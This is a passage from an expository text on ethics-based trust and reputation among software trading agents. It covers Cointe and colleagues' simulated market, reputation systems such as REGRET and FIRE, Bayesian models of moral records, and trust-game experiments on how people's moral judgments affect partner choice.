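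A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players have to defect in a little under 60% of these meetings to make cheating and then changing names unprofitable. This also hurts honest newcomers. Each defection reduces the pair's total payoff from 2 to 1, and the average payoff in the population falls from nearly 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating) does significantly better. Some mistreatment of newcomers is therefore unavoidable in the model as long as players can change names freely.

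Dues are hard to reconcile with ethics-based trust. Under most moral theories, an established agent that cheats an innocent newcomer does wrong, so a judge would have to lower that agent's image or make an exception for dues. Milder forms may be easier to justify. Friedman and Resnick mention that when strangers trade cards for the game Magic online, the trader without an established reputation has to send a card first. A judge can also give newcomers a lower starting score by adding more imaginary wrong actions to the Beta estimate. With one imaginary right action and three wrong ones, a newcomer starts at 0.25 and needs four right actions in a row to get above 0.6.

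Moral records have an advantage over performance records for judging newcomers. A performance record can't begin until somebody takes the risk of dealing with the newcomer, but in a market where all orders are visible, a judge can watch how the newcomer treats other traders before giving it any business. The newcomer may be on its best behavior, especially if behaving well requires little sacrifice.

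A judge could also base its first image of a newcomer on the newcomer's group, such as all the brokers at one company. In Bonnet's slides, a judge can also aggregate its verdicts over sets of agents. The newcomer would then get credit or blame for other agents' actions, and the same slides list non-discrimination among the ethical issues that multi-agent systems raise.

Making names harder to replace would reduce the need for any of this. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest players. They prefer identifiers that an intermediary issues only once to each person for each area of activity. Players would distrust everyone who used an ordinary name, so anyone who wanted to be trusted would have to use the permanent one. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify an identifier without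 seeing it, so the person behind it remains anonymous.

For software agents, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to the owners. Otherwise an owner could retire a broker with a bad record and register an identical copy. The owner could also keep a broker's name and replace the program behind it, so that the new program inherits the old one's good record. A judge that learns of the replacement can start a new window from that date, but must then treat an established name as a newcomer.

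## Testing ethics-based trust in a simulated asset market

Cointe and colleagues tested these images and trust decisions in a version of their simulated market where traders judge one another as well as themselves. Their 2017 conference slides summarize the first results. In his doctoral thesis, *Jugement éthique pour la décision et la coopération dans les systèmes multi-agents*, which he defended that December, Cointe (2017) used experiments to examine how judgment affects traders' behavior and how good their images of one another are. The most detailed account is the chapter on ethics-based cooperation, which the three researchers presented in Stockholm in 2018 and published in *Advances in Social Simulation*, edited by Verhagen, Borit and colleagues (2020).

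### The traders

The market in the 2017 tests had six assets, and every trader started with a random portfolio. Some traders had various kinds of ethics, and others had none. The 2020 chapter describes random traders and ethical traders, which choose their trades much as they did in 2016. Some random traders deal in a single asset and others in every asset.

The ethical traders form three groups with different theories of the good. Bonnet's slides, which appear to show the same experiment, label two groups "eco-responsible" and "political benevolence" and show the judges separately. The eco-responsible traders presumably have the environmental values described earlier. Cointe and colleagues do not define political benevolence in the chapter, so readers can't tell how much its verdicts should differ from the environmental ones.

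### What a judge observes

Everyone in the market can see the whole order book, which lists the orders waiting for a match. For each waiting order and completed trade, traders can see who placed it, whether it was to buy or sell, and its asset, volume, price and date. When a buy order matches a sell order, the judges receive a message and update their images of both parties. Every trade has the same weight, and the label cutoffs are those in Bonnet's slides.

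The judges evaluate only completed trades, so the manipulating broker's canceled orders would not affect its image. A designer could correct this by having judges evaluate cancellations too.

An image changes quickly at first and then more slowly. The tenth trade can move the score by at most 0.1, and the hundredth by at most 0.01. Suppose each of a trader's trades has an independent 70% chance of being right by the judge's standards. After ten trades, the trader has a 15% chance of scoring below 0.6, the threshold for "conformant". After a hundred, the chance is about 1%.

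### What the images showed

Cointe and colleagues plotted one judge's ethical images of the other traders over time.

| Trader | Image |
|---|---|
| Random, deals only in assets the judge approves of | Stays at 1.0 |
| Random, deals only in assets the judge objects to | Stays at 0 |
| Ethical, compared with others that have the same ethics | Similar scores |
| All others | Slowly converges to a value that depends on the trader's behavior |

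The main finding, as summarized in the 2017 slides, is that images converged to values consistent with the traders' ethical settings. Cointe and colleagues do not report how many traders were in each group, how many times they ran the simulation, or how often a judge gave a trader the wrong label. The plot therefore illustrates the result but does not show how reliable it is.

Convergence by itself is weak evidence, because a running average of verdicts on a trader with fixed habits settles down even if the verdicts make no sense. For example, a judge that approved only of companies whose names begin with A would also form stable images of traders. The scores themselves are more informative. Traders with the same ethics ended up with similar scores, and other traders' scores depended on what they did. A judge can therefore tell some traders apart by their trades, without access to their values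 or rules.

The setting made this easy in ways that a real market would not. The traders' ethics were fixed, and the program applied them to every trade. The judge saw all the trades and knew who had made them. The same researchers wrote both the traders' ethics and the procedure for judging them, using one vocabulary of values for everybody.

An image does not capture why an agent acts as it does, as the random traders with perfect scores show. They have no values, rules or principles, and score 1.0 only because someone assigned them to a share that the judge likes. If their owner let them trade all six assets, their conduct would change immediately. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model checks only whether behavior conforms to an ethics, not the intentions behind it. Such a check may be enough for a client that cares only about what its partner does, as long as the partner's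 circumstances stay the same.

A perfect score is also higher than expected if the judge considered profitability. The judge's strategy does not recommend both buying and selling a share at the same time, so a random trader will often go against it. Under the three principles described earlier, the judge should disapprove of some of those trades. The traders have a further principle, based on Aristotle's ethics, which may explain the difference. But the constant scores of 0 and 1.0 suggest that the verdicts on these traders depended only on the asset. If that was true of every trader, an image was just the proportion of a trader's deals that were in approved companies, and counting those deals would have produced the same scores.

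A low score is also difficult to interpret. Cointe and colleagues note that a judge can't tell why it finds another agent's behavior unethical, since the two may have different moral theories or different beliefs about the situation. A politically benevolent trader that never breaks its own rules could therefore get a lower score from an environmental judge than a random trader that happens to deal only in Legrand.

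### How trust enters the choice of partner

When a trader's label reaches a threshold set in the program, the judge adds a belief that it trusts the trader with respect to certain moral rules. The plan printed in the chapter has no step that removes this belief if the label later falls. Unless another part of the program does, a trader can keep trust that it earned by luck. For example, if the threshold is "conformant", a trader that acts rightly only three times in ten has a 30% chance of earning lasting trust with its first trade. Requiring a minimum number of trades and withdrawing trust when the label falls would solve the problem.

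Cointe and colleagues suggest ways trust could affect later decisions. An agent that values responsibility might delegate tasks only to agents it trusts. Another might have a moral rule against being dishonest towards an agent it trusts to be honest. But the rules they describe for the market traders concern companies and the environment, and none involves trust. In the simulation as described, trust changes what a judge believes about other traders but doesn't affect what it buys or from whom.

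Cointe and colleagues conclude that they demonstrated how agents can use images to decide whom to trust, in order to cooperate and delegate. The simulation supports the claim about trust, but no cooperation or delegation in it depends on whom the agents trust. GREYC, the computing laboratory in Caen where Bonnet works, describes the software more modestly, as a simulation in which agents trade according to ethical considerations and evaluate one another's behavior.

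The order book also makes it hard for traders to choose partners. In the closely related version of the market in Cointe and colleagues' 2017 journal article, an order can set a price limit but does not name a counterparty. To add prices to their example, suppose a trader offers 13 shares for at least 20 euros each, and the best waiting bid is for 8 shares at 20 euros. Whoever placed that bid gets the 8 shares, and the other 5 stay on offer at 20 euros.

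Cointe and colleagues do not describe any way for a trader to refuse a counterparty. A trader could improvise by checking who had placed the best bid, since waiting orders carry names, and holding off on selling if it distrusted the bidder. But it could not skip this bid and sell to the next bidder, because the book matches the best price first. It also could not control who accepted its own order once that order was in the book. A distrusted bidder would lose little from such a refusal, since the book would match it with the next seller who didn't check.

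### Designing a better test

Cointe and colleagues published the simulator's source code, so other researchers could build on it. The main change would be to let clients choose brokers by name. Brokers would also need to be able to fail their clients. The order book completes every matched trade automatically, so no trader can deliver late or keep the money, and a performance record that tracked delivery would show no failures for anyone.

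A researcher could give each broker two settings, one for how reliably it serves clients and one for how it treats third parties. In some markets the two would be unrelated, and in others brokers that wronged third parties would also tend to fail their clients. The researcher would then run the same market several times, changing only how clients choose brokers.

| How clients choose a broker | Purpose of the run |
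|---|---|
| At random | Provides a baseline |
| By performance record | Measures the benefit of ordinary reputation |
| By moral record | Measures the benefit of moral judgment alone |
| By both records | Tests whether moral judgment adds to ordinary reputation |
| By the share of trades in approved companies | Tests whether the full ethical procedure improves on a simple list |
| By moral records shuffled among the brokers | Tests whether being choosy is enough |
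| By the brokers' true settings | Shows the best result that perfect information allows |

The run with shuffled records is important because refusing partners can itself have effects, such as concentrating business on a few brokers or reducing the number of deals. With shuffled records, clients turn down about as many brokers as before, but their refusals are unrelated to how those brokers behaved. If clients did just as well in this run, the content of the moral records could not explain their success.

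The experiment needs several measures because ethics-based trust could succeed on one and fail on another. The most direct one measures how well a record predicts a broker's next action. Before each deal, the client would state a probability that the broker will deliver. The researcher would score the forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for delivery and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the broker delivers and 0.81 if it doesn't. If clients with both the moral and performance records average a lower penalty than clients with only the performance record, the moral record contains extra information about delivery.

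The researcher should also measure clients' profits and the harm that brokers do to third parties. Clients that choose by moral record might earn no more than others but send less business to manipulators. An owner who objects to profiting from harm would count that as a success, but comparing profits alone would not reveal it. The researcher should separately count the acceptable brokers that clients refuse and the wrongdoers that they accept. A client that refuses every broker never accepts a wrongdoer, so it would look perfect if the researcher counted only the second kind of error.

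If traders could attach a list of excluded counterparties to an order, a modified order book could measure how much money a refusal costs them. In the earlier example, the trader with 13 shares might be willing to accept as little as 18 euros per share. The book has bids for 8 shares at 20 euros, 10 at 19 and 8 at 18. Without exclusions, the trader sells 8 shares at 20 euros and 5 at 19, for a total of 255 euros. If it excludes the best bidder, it sells 10 at 19 and 3 at 18, for a total of 244 euros, which is 11 euros or about 4% less. In a market with fewer bids, the cost would be higher, and the trader might not find a buyer at all.

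The published tests also include no trader that tries to deceive the judges. A better test would include some brokers that behave well until clients trust them and then start to cheat. With equal weights and the whole record, a broker that has made 100 right trades falls below a score of 0.6 only after 67 wrong trades in a row. If the judge looks only at the last 20 trades, the broker falls below 0.6 after nine. A simulation in which no trader changes its behavior would make the longer record look better, because old evidence would never go out of date.

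Other brokers could hide some of their trades, place orders that they mean to cancel, or make unethical trades through a second account. The judges should sometimes be wrong about the facts, such as what a company does. The researcher could then gradually increase the share of hidden trades or mistaken beliefs to find the point at which moral records stop being useful.

Finally, the comparison needs many runs. Traders in the same market affect one another's prices and opportunities, so their results are not independent, and it is safer to treat each run, rather than each trader, as one observation. The researcher could test every way of choosing brokers with the same starting portfolios and random draws, then compare the averages over many such sets of runs. Clients should also make each forecast before they see the outcome. Otherwise a record could appear to predict conduct that it already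 included.

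## When a moral record tells more than a performance record

If a broker has filled every order on time and at the quoted price, its client has good reason to ignore the broker's ethics. The delivery record measures what the client is paying for and takes little work to keep. Keeping a moral record too is worth the extra work only if it improves the client's forecasts or if the client cares about the conduct itself.

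### What performance-based systems record

Sabater and Sierra describe a typical performance-based system in *REGRET*, which compares what happened with what two agents had agreed. In their example, a buyer expects goods of quality A on 10 February for a price of 2,000. The goods arrive on 15 February at the agreed price, but the buyer considers them quality C. The buyer rates each aspect of the sale between −1 and 1, and gives the late delivery −0.5.

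REGRET averages the ratings for each aspect, with more weight on recent ones, and then combines the averages. To score a "good seller", a buyer might weight delivery date at 0.2, price at 0.2 and quality at 0.6. If it rates the price 1 and both the delivery date and the quality −0.5, the seller scores −0.2 for this sale. A buyer that put 0.6 on price and 0.2 on quality would get +0.4 from the same ratings. When a buyer has little experience of a seller, REGRET can add the experiences of the buyer's own group and the record of the seller's group.

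*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, which uses more sources. A consumer combines its own ratings of a provider with ratings from witnesses, rules about roles (such as "expect total honesty from an agent with the same owner"), and references that the provider has collected from past customers. Providers show only their best references, so the references probably overstate how good the providers are, but they are available almost at once. In a simulated society of 100 providers and 500 consumers, consumers that used references did better after five interactions than consumers that relied on their own experience did after more than 100.

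To choose a provider, a consumer in the simulation compares the best-scoring provider it knows with a random one it has no ratings for. It picks each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(expected gain ÷ *T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls over time. If it expects a gain of 5 from the known provider and 2 from the unknown one, it picks the known provider 73% of the time when *T* is 3 and 95% of the time when *T* is 1. It therefore tries unknown providers more often early on and later stays with providers that have served it well.

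Neither system excludes morality altogether. A FIRE consumer can rate a news service on honesty, among other qualities. But each rating comes from a partner, and the traders that the manipulating broker harms would not have dealt with it, so they could not rate it.

A designer could add "treatment of third parties" to REGRET's list of aspects and let a judge like the one in Cointe and colleagues' model supply the ratings. But if the three service aspects together carry 60% of the weight and treatment of third parties 40%, a manipulator with perfect service (1) and the worst possible moral rating (−1) still scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is a positive reputation. A client that wants to rule out manipulators therefore needs to set a minimum moral rating as well as use the weighted average.

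### Where performance records fail

Sabater and Sierra tested REGRET on a user who behaves well until it has a high reputation, then commits fraud. On a scale from 0 to 3,000, the user reached 2,400 in its first 66 interactions and then behaved like a user who deserved 720. REGRET used only the last 20 ratings and adjusted quickly, unlike Amazon's auction site at the time, which averaged all ratings. But no method of averaging could have protected the first victim, because the user's record until then contained only good conduct.

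Cheats can also vary their conduct with the size of the deal. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) simulated sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. In four of the five reputation systems tested, these sellers earned 126% to 225% of what honest sellers earned. They earned only 35% in the fifth, which weighted each sale by its value when calculating a seller's reputation.

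Some cheating never reaches the record. Kadens (2019), in *Cheating Pays*, argues that reputation may restrain merchants from big cheats but often doesn't stop small ones, because they are hard to discover. Whoever keeps the record may also have reasons to make it look too good. In a theoretical model by Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), a platform that earns commission on sales has an incentive to inflate its sellers' ratings.

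These are arguably reasons to keep better performance records. Clients can weight ratings by value, audit small deals and keep their own scores, all without taking a view about ethics. A moral record would not necessarily do better, since small wrongs against third parties are hard to discover too. But even a better performance record can't cover conduct that no one has had occasion to observe. If a broker has only handled small orders, clients can't learn what it would do with a large one by weighting the small ones differently.

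### How good conduct toward others can predict reliability

Suppose brokers are either reliable or opportunistic, and a client considers the two types equally likely. Both types always deliver on small orders, where cheating is not worth the trouble. Their performance records are therefore identical, and more small deliveries would not help the client tell them apart. They differ in how they treat large orders and third parties. The figures below are illustrative.

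| | Reliable broker | Opportunistic broker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any moral evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of betraying the client on a large order | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Chance of harming a third party in any one dealing | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Chance of five harmless dealings in a row | 0.95⁵ = 0.774 | 0.60⁵ = 0.078 |

The client would gain 10 from a large order if the broker delivered and lose 30 if the broker betrayed it. Without moral evidence, the chance of betrayal is the average of 0.05 and 0.60, or 0.325. The expected result of the order is 0.675 × 10 − 0.325 × 30 = −3, so the client should not place it.

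Now suppose the client has watched the broker in five dealings with other agents and seen no harm to third parties. The client uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, multiplying the initial probability of each type by the chance that this type would have produced the evidence, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Because the two types started out equally likely, the probability that the broker is reliable is now 0.774 ÷ (0.774 + 0.078) = 0.91. The chance of betrayal falls to 0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.60, or about 0.10. The expected result is now 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = +6, so the client should accept.

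The client should accept whenever the chance of betrayal is below 0.25, and two harmless dealings are enough to bring it that low. A harmful dealing counts for much more than a harmless one. Each harmless dealing multiplies the odds that the broker is reliable by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, while each harmful one divides them by 8. If one of the five dealings had been harmful, the probability that the broker is reliable would be 0.44 and the client should refuse. The client would need to see at least six harmless dealings alongside the harmful one before accepting.

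The same figures show how much the moral record is worth in money. A client with no moral record to consult refuses every large order and earns nothing. A client that watches five of each broker's dealings and accepts only brokers that did no harm in them will accept 77% of reliable brokers and 8% of opportunists. The table shows the average gain per broker considered, before subtracting the cost of watching.

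| Dealings watched | Record that justifies accepting | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | No harm | 1.09 |
| 5 | No harm | 2.55 |
| 10 | At most one harmful dealing | 3.33 |
| Perfect knowledge of the broker's type | – | 4.00 |

Watching a broker's first five dealings is worth 2.55, and watching the next five adds only 0.78. If watching costs 0.2 per dealing, each set of five costs 1, so it is worth watching the first five but not the next five.

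### When a moral record predicts nothing

The result depends on reliable and opportunistic brokers doing harm at different rates. Suppose the client's only moral rule is against trading shares in EDF, and both types of broker trade them in 40% of their dealings. The chance of five dealings without an EDF trade is then 0.078 for either type, so the client learns something about what the broker likes to trade but nothing about whether it will deliver. The probability that the broker is reliable stays at 0.50, and the client should still refuse.

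A moral record also adds little if the performance record is already strong enough to settle the client's choice. Suppose that opportunists are often late with small orders too, and that a long record of punctual delivery has raised the probability that a broker is reliable to 0.95. The client should accept. If it then sees the broker harm a third party, the probability falls to 0.70, but the client should still accept.

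Opportunists may also behave better when they know someone is watching. If they cut their rate of harm from 40% to 15%, the client's expected gain after five harmless dealings is very close to zero. If they cut it to 5%, they look the same as reliable brokers, and the moral record has no predictive value. The record is most useful when an opportunist would have to give up a lot to fake good conduct, or doesn't know who might become a client.

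The calculation also treats the five dealings as independent. Five orders placed within a minute by the same rule are closer to a single piece of evidence, so a judge that counts them separately will be too confident.

The client therefore needs to know how often agents that harm outsiders later betray their partners. The Beta estimate doesn't provide this rate, so in a real market someone has to measure it.

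### Theories of trust that include morality

Some influential theories of trust imply, for different reasons, that ethics should matter to a client. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) identify three factors that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence toward the truster, and integrity. Integrity means adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

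A delivery record is good evidence of ability and some evidence of benevolence. The broker that manipulates markets may have both, since it serves its clients well and may favor them. Whether it has integrity depends on what the client thinks of market manipulation. A broker that always follows principles the client rejects still lacks integrity in that client's eyes. This fits Cointe and colleagues' model, in which each judge applies its own moral theory.

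However, the theory of Mayer and colleagues is about what makes people seem trustworthy, so it does not show that people who look for integrity make better forecasts than those who look only at ability. In the Bayesian example, a client could sincerely regard avoiding EDF as a matter of integrity and still learn nothing about whether a broker will deliver.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) come closer to a predictive argument. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, they argue against reducing trust to one number, the probability that someone will do as hoped. They imagine an anxious father, Mr. Brown, whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's education, character and morality, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs grounds for an estimate. On their view, trust consists of beliefs about another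 agent's mind and circumstances, and the probability comes from those beliefs.

They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strength of three beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity means that circumstances allow the agent to act. Willingness is itself the product of two beliefs, that the agent intends to act and that it will persist. Suppose a client rates one broker at 0.8 for opportunity, 1.0 for ability and 0.9 for willingness, and another at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The ratings multiply to 0.72 for both, but the client should respond differently, because the first broker may need a more reliable connection to the market and the second may need a contract with penalties. A client that stored only the 0.72 could not tell which remedy suits which broker.

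Morality can affect willingness, though it has no term of its own in this formula. In the Bayesian example, five harmless dealings raise the client's belief that the broker will deliver, from 0.675 to 0.90, but don't change its beliefs about ability or opportunity. The formula multiplies the beliefs as though they were independent, but they may not be. For example, a broker may become less willing when it finds an order difficult.

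Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow an agent to set a limit on the damage it will accept, whatever the odds. A client that could not survive a loss of 30 might refuse the large order even with an expected gain of 6. Evidence about a broker's character cannot overcome such a limit unless it rules out betrayal entirely.

Kuipers argues that ethics benefits society as a whole, partly because shared ethical principles show people how to be trustworthy and how to recognize others who are. Trust makes cooperation possible, and cooperation produces resources that help the society survive. Kuipers warns that a decision-making program will deliberately exploit its partners' vulnerability if the quantity it maximizes leaves out trust and the welfare of society. Such exploitation makes people less willing to trust one another.

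This gives a client a further reason to avoid a manipulator that serves it well. If manipulation spreads, traders may leave the market, and the client may end up with fewer partners and worse prices. But one client's refusal has little effect on the market, and that client bears the whole loss from refusing. A purely self-interested client would prefer that others refuse, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Kuipers's argument is therefore stronger as advice to people who design many agents or set a market's rules than to a single client.

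### Trust based on shared values

A client could compare an agent's values directly with its own instead of inferring the agent's character from its conduct. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) formalize this idea in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*. They argue that past observations are of little help in an unfamiliar situation, but that knowing what another agent values may still help. For example, if you and your architect both value beauty, you can trust the architect to design something beautiful.

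Their general formula adds two weighted terms, one for an agent's reliability in the past and one for what the client knows about it. They then set reliability aside and measure only the values relevant to the task:

trust = number of shared values − number of the client's values that conflict with the other agent's

Chhogyal and colleagues use letters for values, but the calculation is easier to follow with names. Suppose a client values honesty, privacy, caution and the environment, and a broker values honesty, privacy, risk-taking, quick profit and loyalty. They share honesty and privacy, but the client's caution conflicts with both the broker's risk-taking and quick profit. Each agent's trust in the other is the number of shared values minus the number of its own values in conflict, so the client's trust in the broker is 2 − 1 = 1 and the broker's trust in the client is 2 − 2 = 0. Two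 agents can therefore trust each other to different degrees even when both know the same facts.

The model also covers subcontracting. Suppose the client values honesty, privacy, thrift and speed, and its broker values only honesty and privacy. The broker needs a data firm and can choose between one that values only privacy and one that values thrift and speed. None of these values conflict.

| How the broker counts shared values | Firm that values privacy | Firm that values thrift and speed | Choice |
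|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously: client, broker and firm must all share the value | 1 | 0 | Privacy |
| Boldly: the firm must share the value with the client or the broker | 1 | 2 | Thrift and speed |

The bold method counts values that the client has and the broker lacks, which seems fair because the broker is acting for the client. But here it selects a firm that does not value privacy, although both the client and the broker do. If the data are confidential, the cautious choice is probably better. Chhogyal and colleagues proved that when every agent in a chain chooses boldly, total trust along the chain is at least as high as when they all choose cautiously. The bold method counts more shared values to begin with, so this result does not show that bold choices lead to better partners.

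The formula treats all values alike, so sharing thrift and speed outweighs a conflict over honesty. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest adding preferences among values in future work. The formula also rewards long lists of values, since an agent with ten shared values and five conflicts scores 5, while one with four shared values and no conflicts scores 4. The score is a whole number that can be negative, but the paper's general formula requires trust to lie between 0 and 1, so a designer would have to rescale the score before combining it with a measure of reliability.

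The paper reports no experiments. Its model assumes that agents with more values in common should trust each other more, so the model can't be evidence for that idea. The Bayesian example suggests that the assumption will hold when agents with a shared value act differently, in the relevant situation, from agents without it. Knowing that a broker shares the value then helps the client predict the broker's conduct. Honest brokers plausibly handle a large order differently from dishonest ones, but a love of beauty is less likely to make a difference.

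The model also assumes that the client knows the other agent's values for certain. In an open market, an opportunist can easily claim to value honesty. Chhogyal and colleagues mention that a client could instead use its beliefs about the other agent's values, and a moral record is one possible basis for those beliefs. A client that has watched a broker repeatedly give up profit to correct other traders' mistakes has better evidence that the broker values honesty than a client that has only read the broker's profile.

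### Objecting to the conduct itself

An investor who objects to pollution may refuse to deal with a polluter that has never missed a payment and never will. To this investor, the moral record is useful even if it doesn't help predict betrayal. Suppose the reliable and opportunistic brokers in the two-type example were equally unlikely to betray their clients but still harmed third parties at the different rates in the table. Observing five harmless dealings would then not improve the client's forecast of delivery, but it would lower the estimated chance of harm to a third party in the next dealing from 22.5% to 8%.

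Chhogyal and colleagues describe a way to represent this concern but leave it out of their trust formula. Each of an agent's values has a level of satisfaction, which other agents' actions can change. If an investor values the environment, the satisfaction of that value falls when anyone pollutes, so pollution is a loss to the investor as well as to the people who live downstream.

This alone does not give the investor a reason to refuse, because the factory may pollute just as much with someone else's money. Suppose the investment would earn 8 and fund pollution that the investor counts as a loss of 20. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would provide the money instead, investing increases the expected loss from pollution by only 10% of 20, or 2, for a net gain of 6. The investor should refuse if the chance of a replacement is below 60%. At 50%, for example, investing increases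 the expected loss by 10, which is more than the 8 it earns.

An investor with a moral rule against financing polluters could ignore this calculation. The rule concerns what the investor takes part in, so it doesn't matter whether others would invest instead. The investor might refuse even when refusing prevents no pollution, which consequentialists would consider a pointless sacrifice.

A client can have predictive and moral reasons at once, and a designer should store them separately. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the client's expected profit is 10 − 40*p*, where *p* is the chance of betrayal. If the client also assigns a moral penalty *m* to the deal, it should accept when 10 − 40*p* − *m* is above zero. A broker with a *p* of 0.10 offers an expected profit of 6, but the client should refuse if *m* is 8. A program that merged *p* and *m* into a single low trust score would record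 this broker as unreliable. If the client later needed an urgent delivery more than it objected to the broker, the program might pass over the broker most likely to deliver.

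## What experiments with people show about moral signals and partner choice

The example with reliable and opportunistic brokers assumed that an agent's treatment of outsiders is related to its treatment of partners. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions on people, usually by telling them one thing about a stranger's morals and then letting them deal with that stranger for money. Most of these experiments test only whether the moral information changes people's choices. Researchers would also have to measure the stranger's behavior to show that the information predicts it, and then compare payoffs to find out whether people who use the information end up better off.

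### How the trust game works

Many of these experiments use the trust game, played by an investor and a trustee. The investor gets some money, say 30 cents, and decides how much of it to send to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends all 30 cents and the experimenter triples it, the trustee has 90 cents. The trustee can return half, so that both players end up with 45 cents, or keep it all and leave the investor with nothing.

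The sender profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of the money after the experimenter triples it, or more than half if the experimenter doubles it. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

### Refusing to sacrifice one person for five

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the game to test an explanation of why most people think it wrong to kill one person to save several. The explanation is that people who reject such killings seem reliable, so others choose them as partners more often, and evolution may have favored the intuition as a result. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, an Edge conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Crockett says that people cannot directly observe what someone else cares about,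 so they infer it from that person's moral judgments.

The participants were Americans doing paid tasks online. They read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a man called Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then learned how their partner had judged the case. A consequentialist partner said Adam should push, because it is better to save five lives than one. A deontologist partner said he should not, because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Everett and colleagues repeated the experiment with other dilemmas. The table shows the average share of their money that participants sent.

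| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to partner who rejected the killing | Sent to partner who endorsed it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33, in favor of endorsing |

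The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In the version with real money, each participant dealt with only one partner, which made it harder to guess what the researchers expected. The effect was smaller but still clear, and 74% said they would rather play with the deontologist. When Everett and colleagues repeated this version as part of an experiment with 740 people, the effect in the footbridge case was 0.31 on money sent and 0.89 on the same people's ratings of how trustworthy the partner seemed. Ratings alone would therefore have suggested a much stronger preference than the money sent did. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication by other researchers (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) and records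 it as successful.

### Which consequentialist judgments carry a penalty

The other dilemmas show that people do not penalize every judgment that favors the greater good. In the trapdoor case, Adam flips a switch that drops the stranger onto the tracks. The penalty remained, so a dislike of physical assault can't fully explain it. In the switch case, Adam diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. This death is a side effect, whereas in the other two cases the stranger's body stops the trolley. The penalty disappeared in the switch case, and in the larger experiment 64% preferred the consequentialist as a partner.

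In the soldier case, a wounded man begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants sent more money to partners who endorsed killing him. Everett and colleagues then ran a version with 454 participants that varied whether the soldier asked to die or to live. In both cases, partners who would have respected his wishes received more money. The researchers conclude that people care more about whether a partner respects others than whether the partner obeys a fixed rule. Someone willing to use a stranger as a tool might do the same to a partner.

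*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) separates two parts of consequentialism in four studies with 2,086 people. One is instrumental harm, such as injecting laboratory assistants with potentially lethal substances to find out which is a vaccine. The other is impartial beneficence, or giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of family or friends, such as when a grandmother gives $500 to a vaccination charity instead of paying for her grandson's car repairs.

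In a trust game with 953 people and real money, participants sent an average of 20.1 of their 30 cents to partners who rejected instrumental harm and 17.2 to those who endorsed it, an effect size of 0.23. They sent 18.5 cents to partners who rejected impartial beneficence and 18.6 to those who endorsed it. A prisoner's dilemma with 485 people showed the same pattern. In the instrumental harm case, 73% cooperated with a non-consequentialist and 57% with a consequentialist. In the impartial beneficence case, which involved a grandson, nearly 72% cooperated with either type of partner.

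Participants thought that impartial consequentialists would make worse friends and spouses. But they didn't consistently expect them to make worse bosses, and in two of the four studies they expected them to make better political leaders. So the penalty depends on the role as well as the moral judgment. In the 2018 trust game it also depended on the dilemma, since the effect came from the vaccine dilemma and not the footbridge dilemma. The researchers suspect that online participants had seen the footbridge dilemma too often.

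### Do people simply trust those who agree with them?

Everett and colleagues concluded in 2016 that agreement alone does not explain why participants prefer deontologists as partners. Most participants agree with deontologists in rejecting the killing in the footbridge case, but those who gave the consequentialist answer mostly showed no preference for either partner.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found strong evidence that people prefer partners who agree with them. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. In their dilemma, a doctor in a military hospital can redirect a gas leak from a room full of patients to a room with one soldier. The 930 participants each played trust games with eight partners whose judgments they knew, and could send each one up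 to 10 credits.

Participants sent more credits to partners who shared their view on redirecting the gas. The difference was about 2.7 credits among participants who favored redirecting it and about 1.5 among those who opposed it. Details of the dilemma, such as whether the gas was lethal, mattered much less. Most participants favored redirecting the gas, so consequentialists received more money overall, the reverse of the usual result.

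Bostyn and colleagues excluded 470 of the 1,400 people they recruited, mainly because of a comprehension question they later thought was confusing. Including everyone hardly changed the results. A pilot study also found that people preferred partners who agreed with them in the footbridge case. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers dismissed this preference too soon because they mostly used dilemmas in which the majority rejects the sacrifice. It is therefore unsafe to claim that people generally trust deontologists more. Like the judges in Cointe and colleagues' model, these participants seem to have assessed partners largely by their own moral views.

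### Whether the preferred partners deserve more trust

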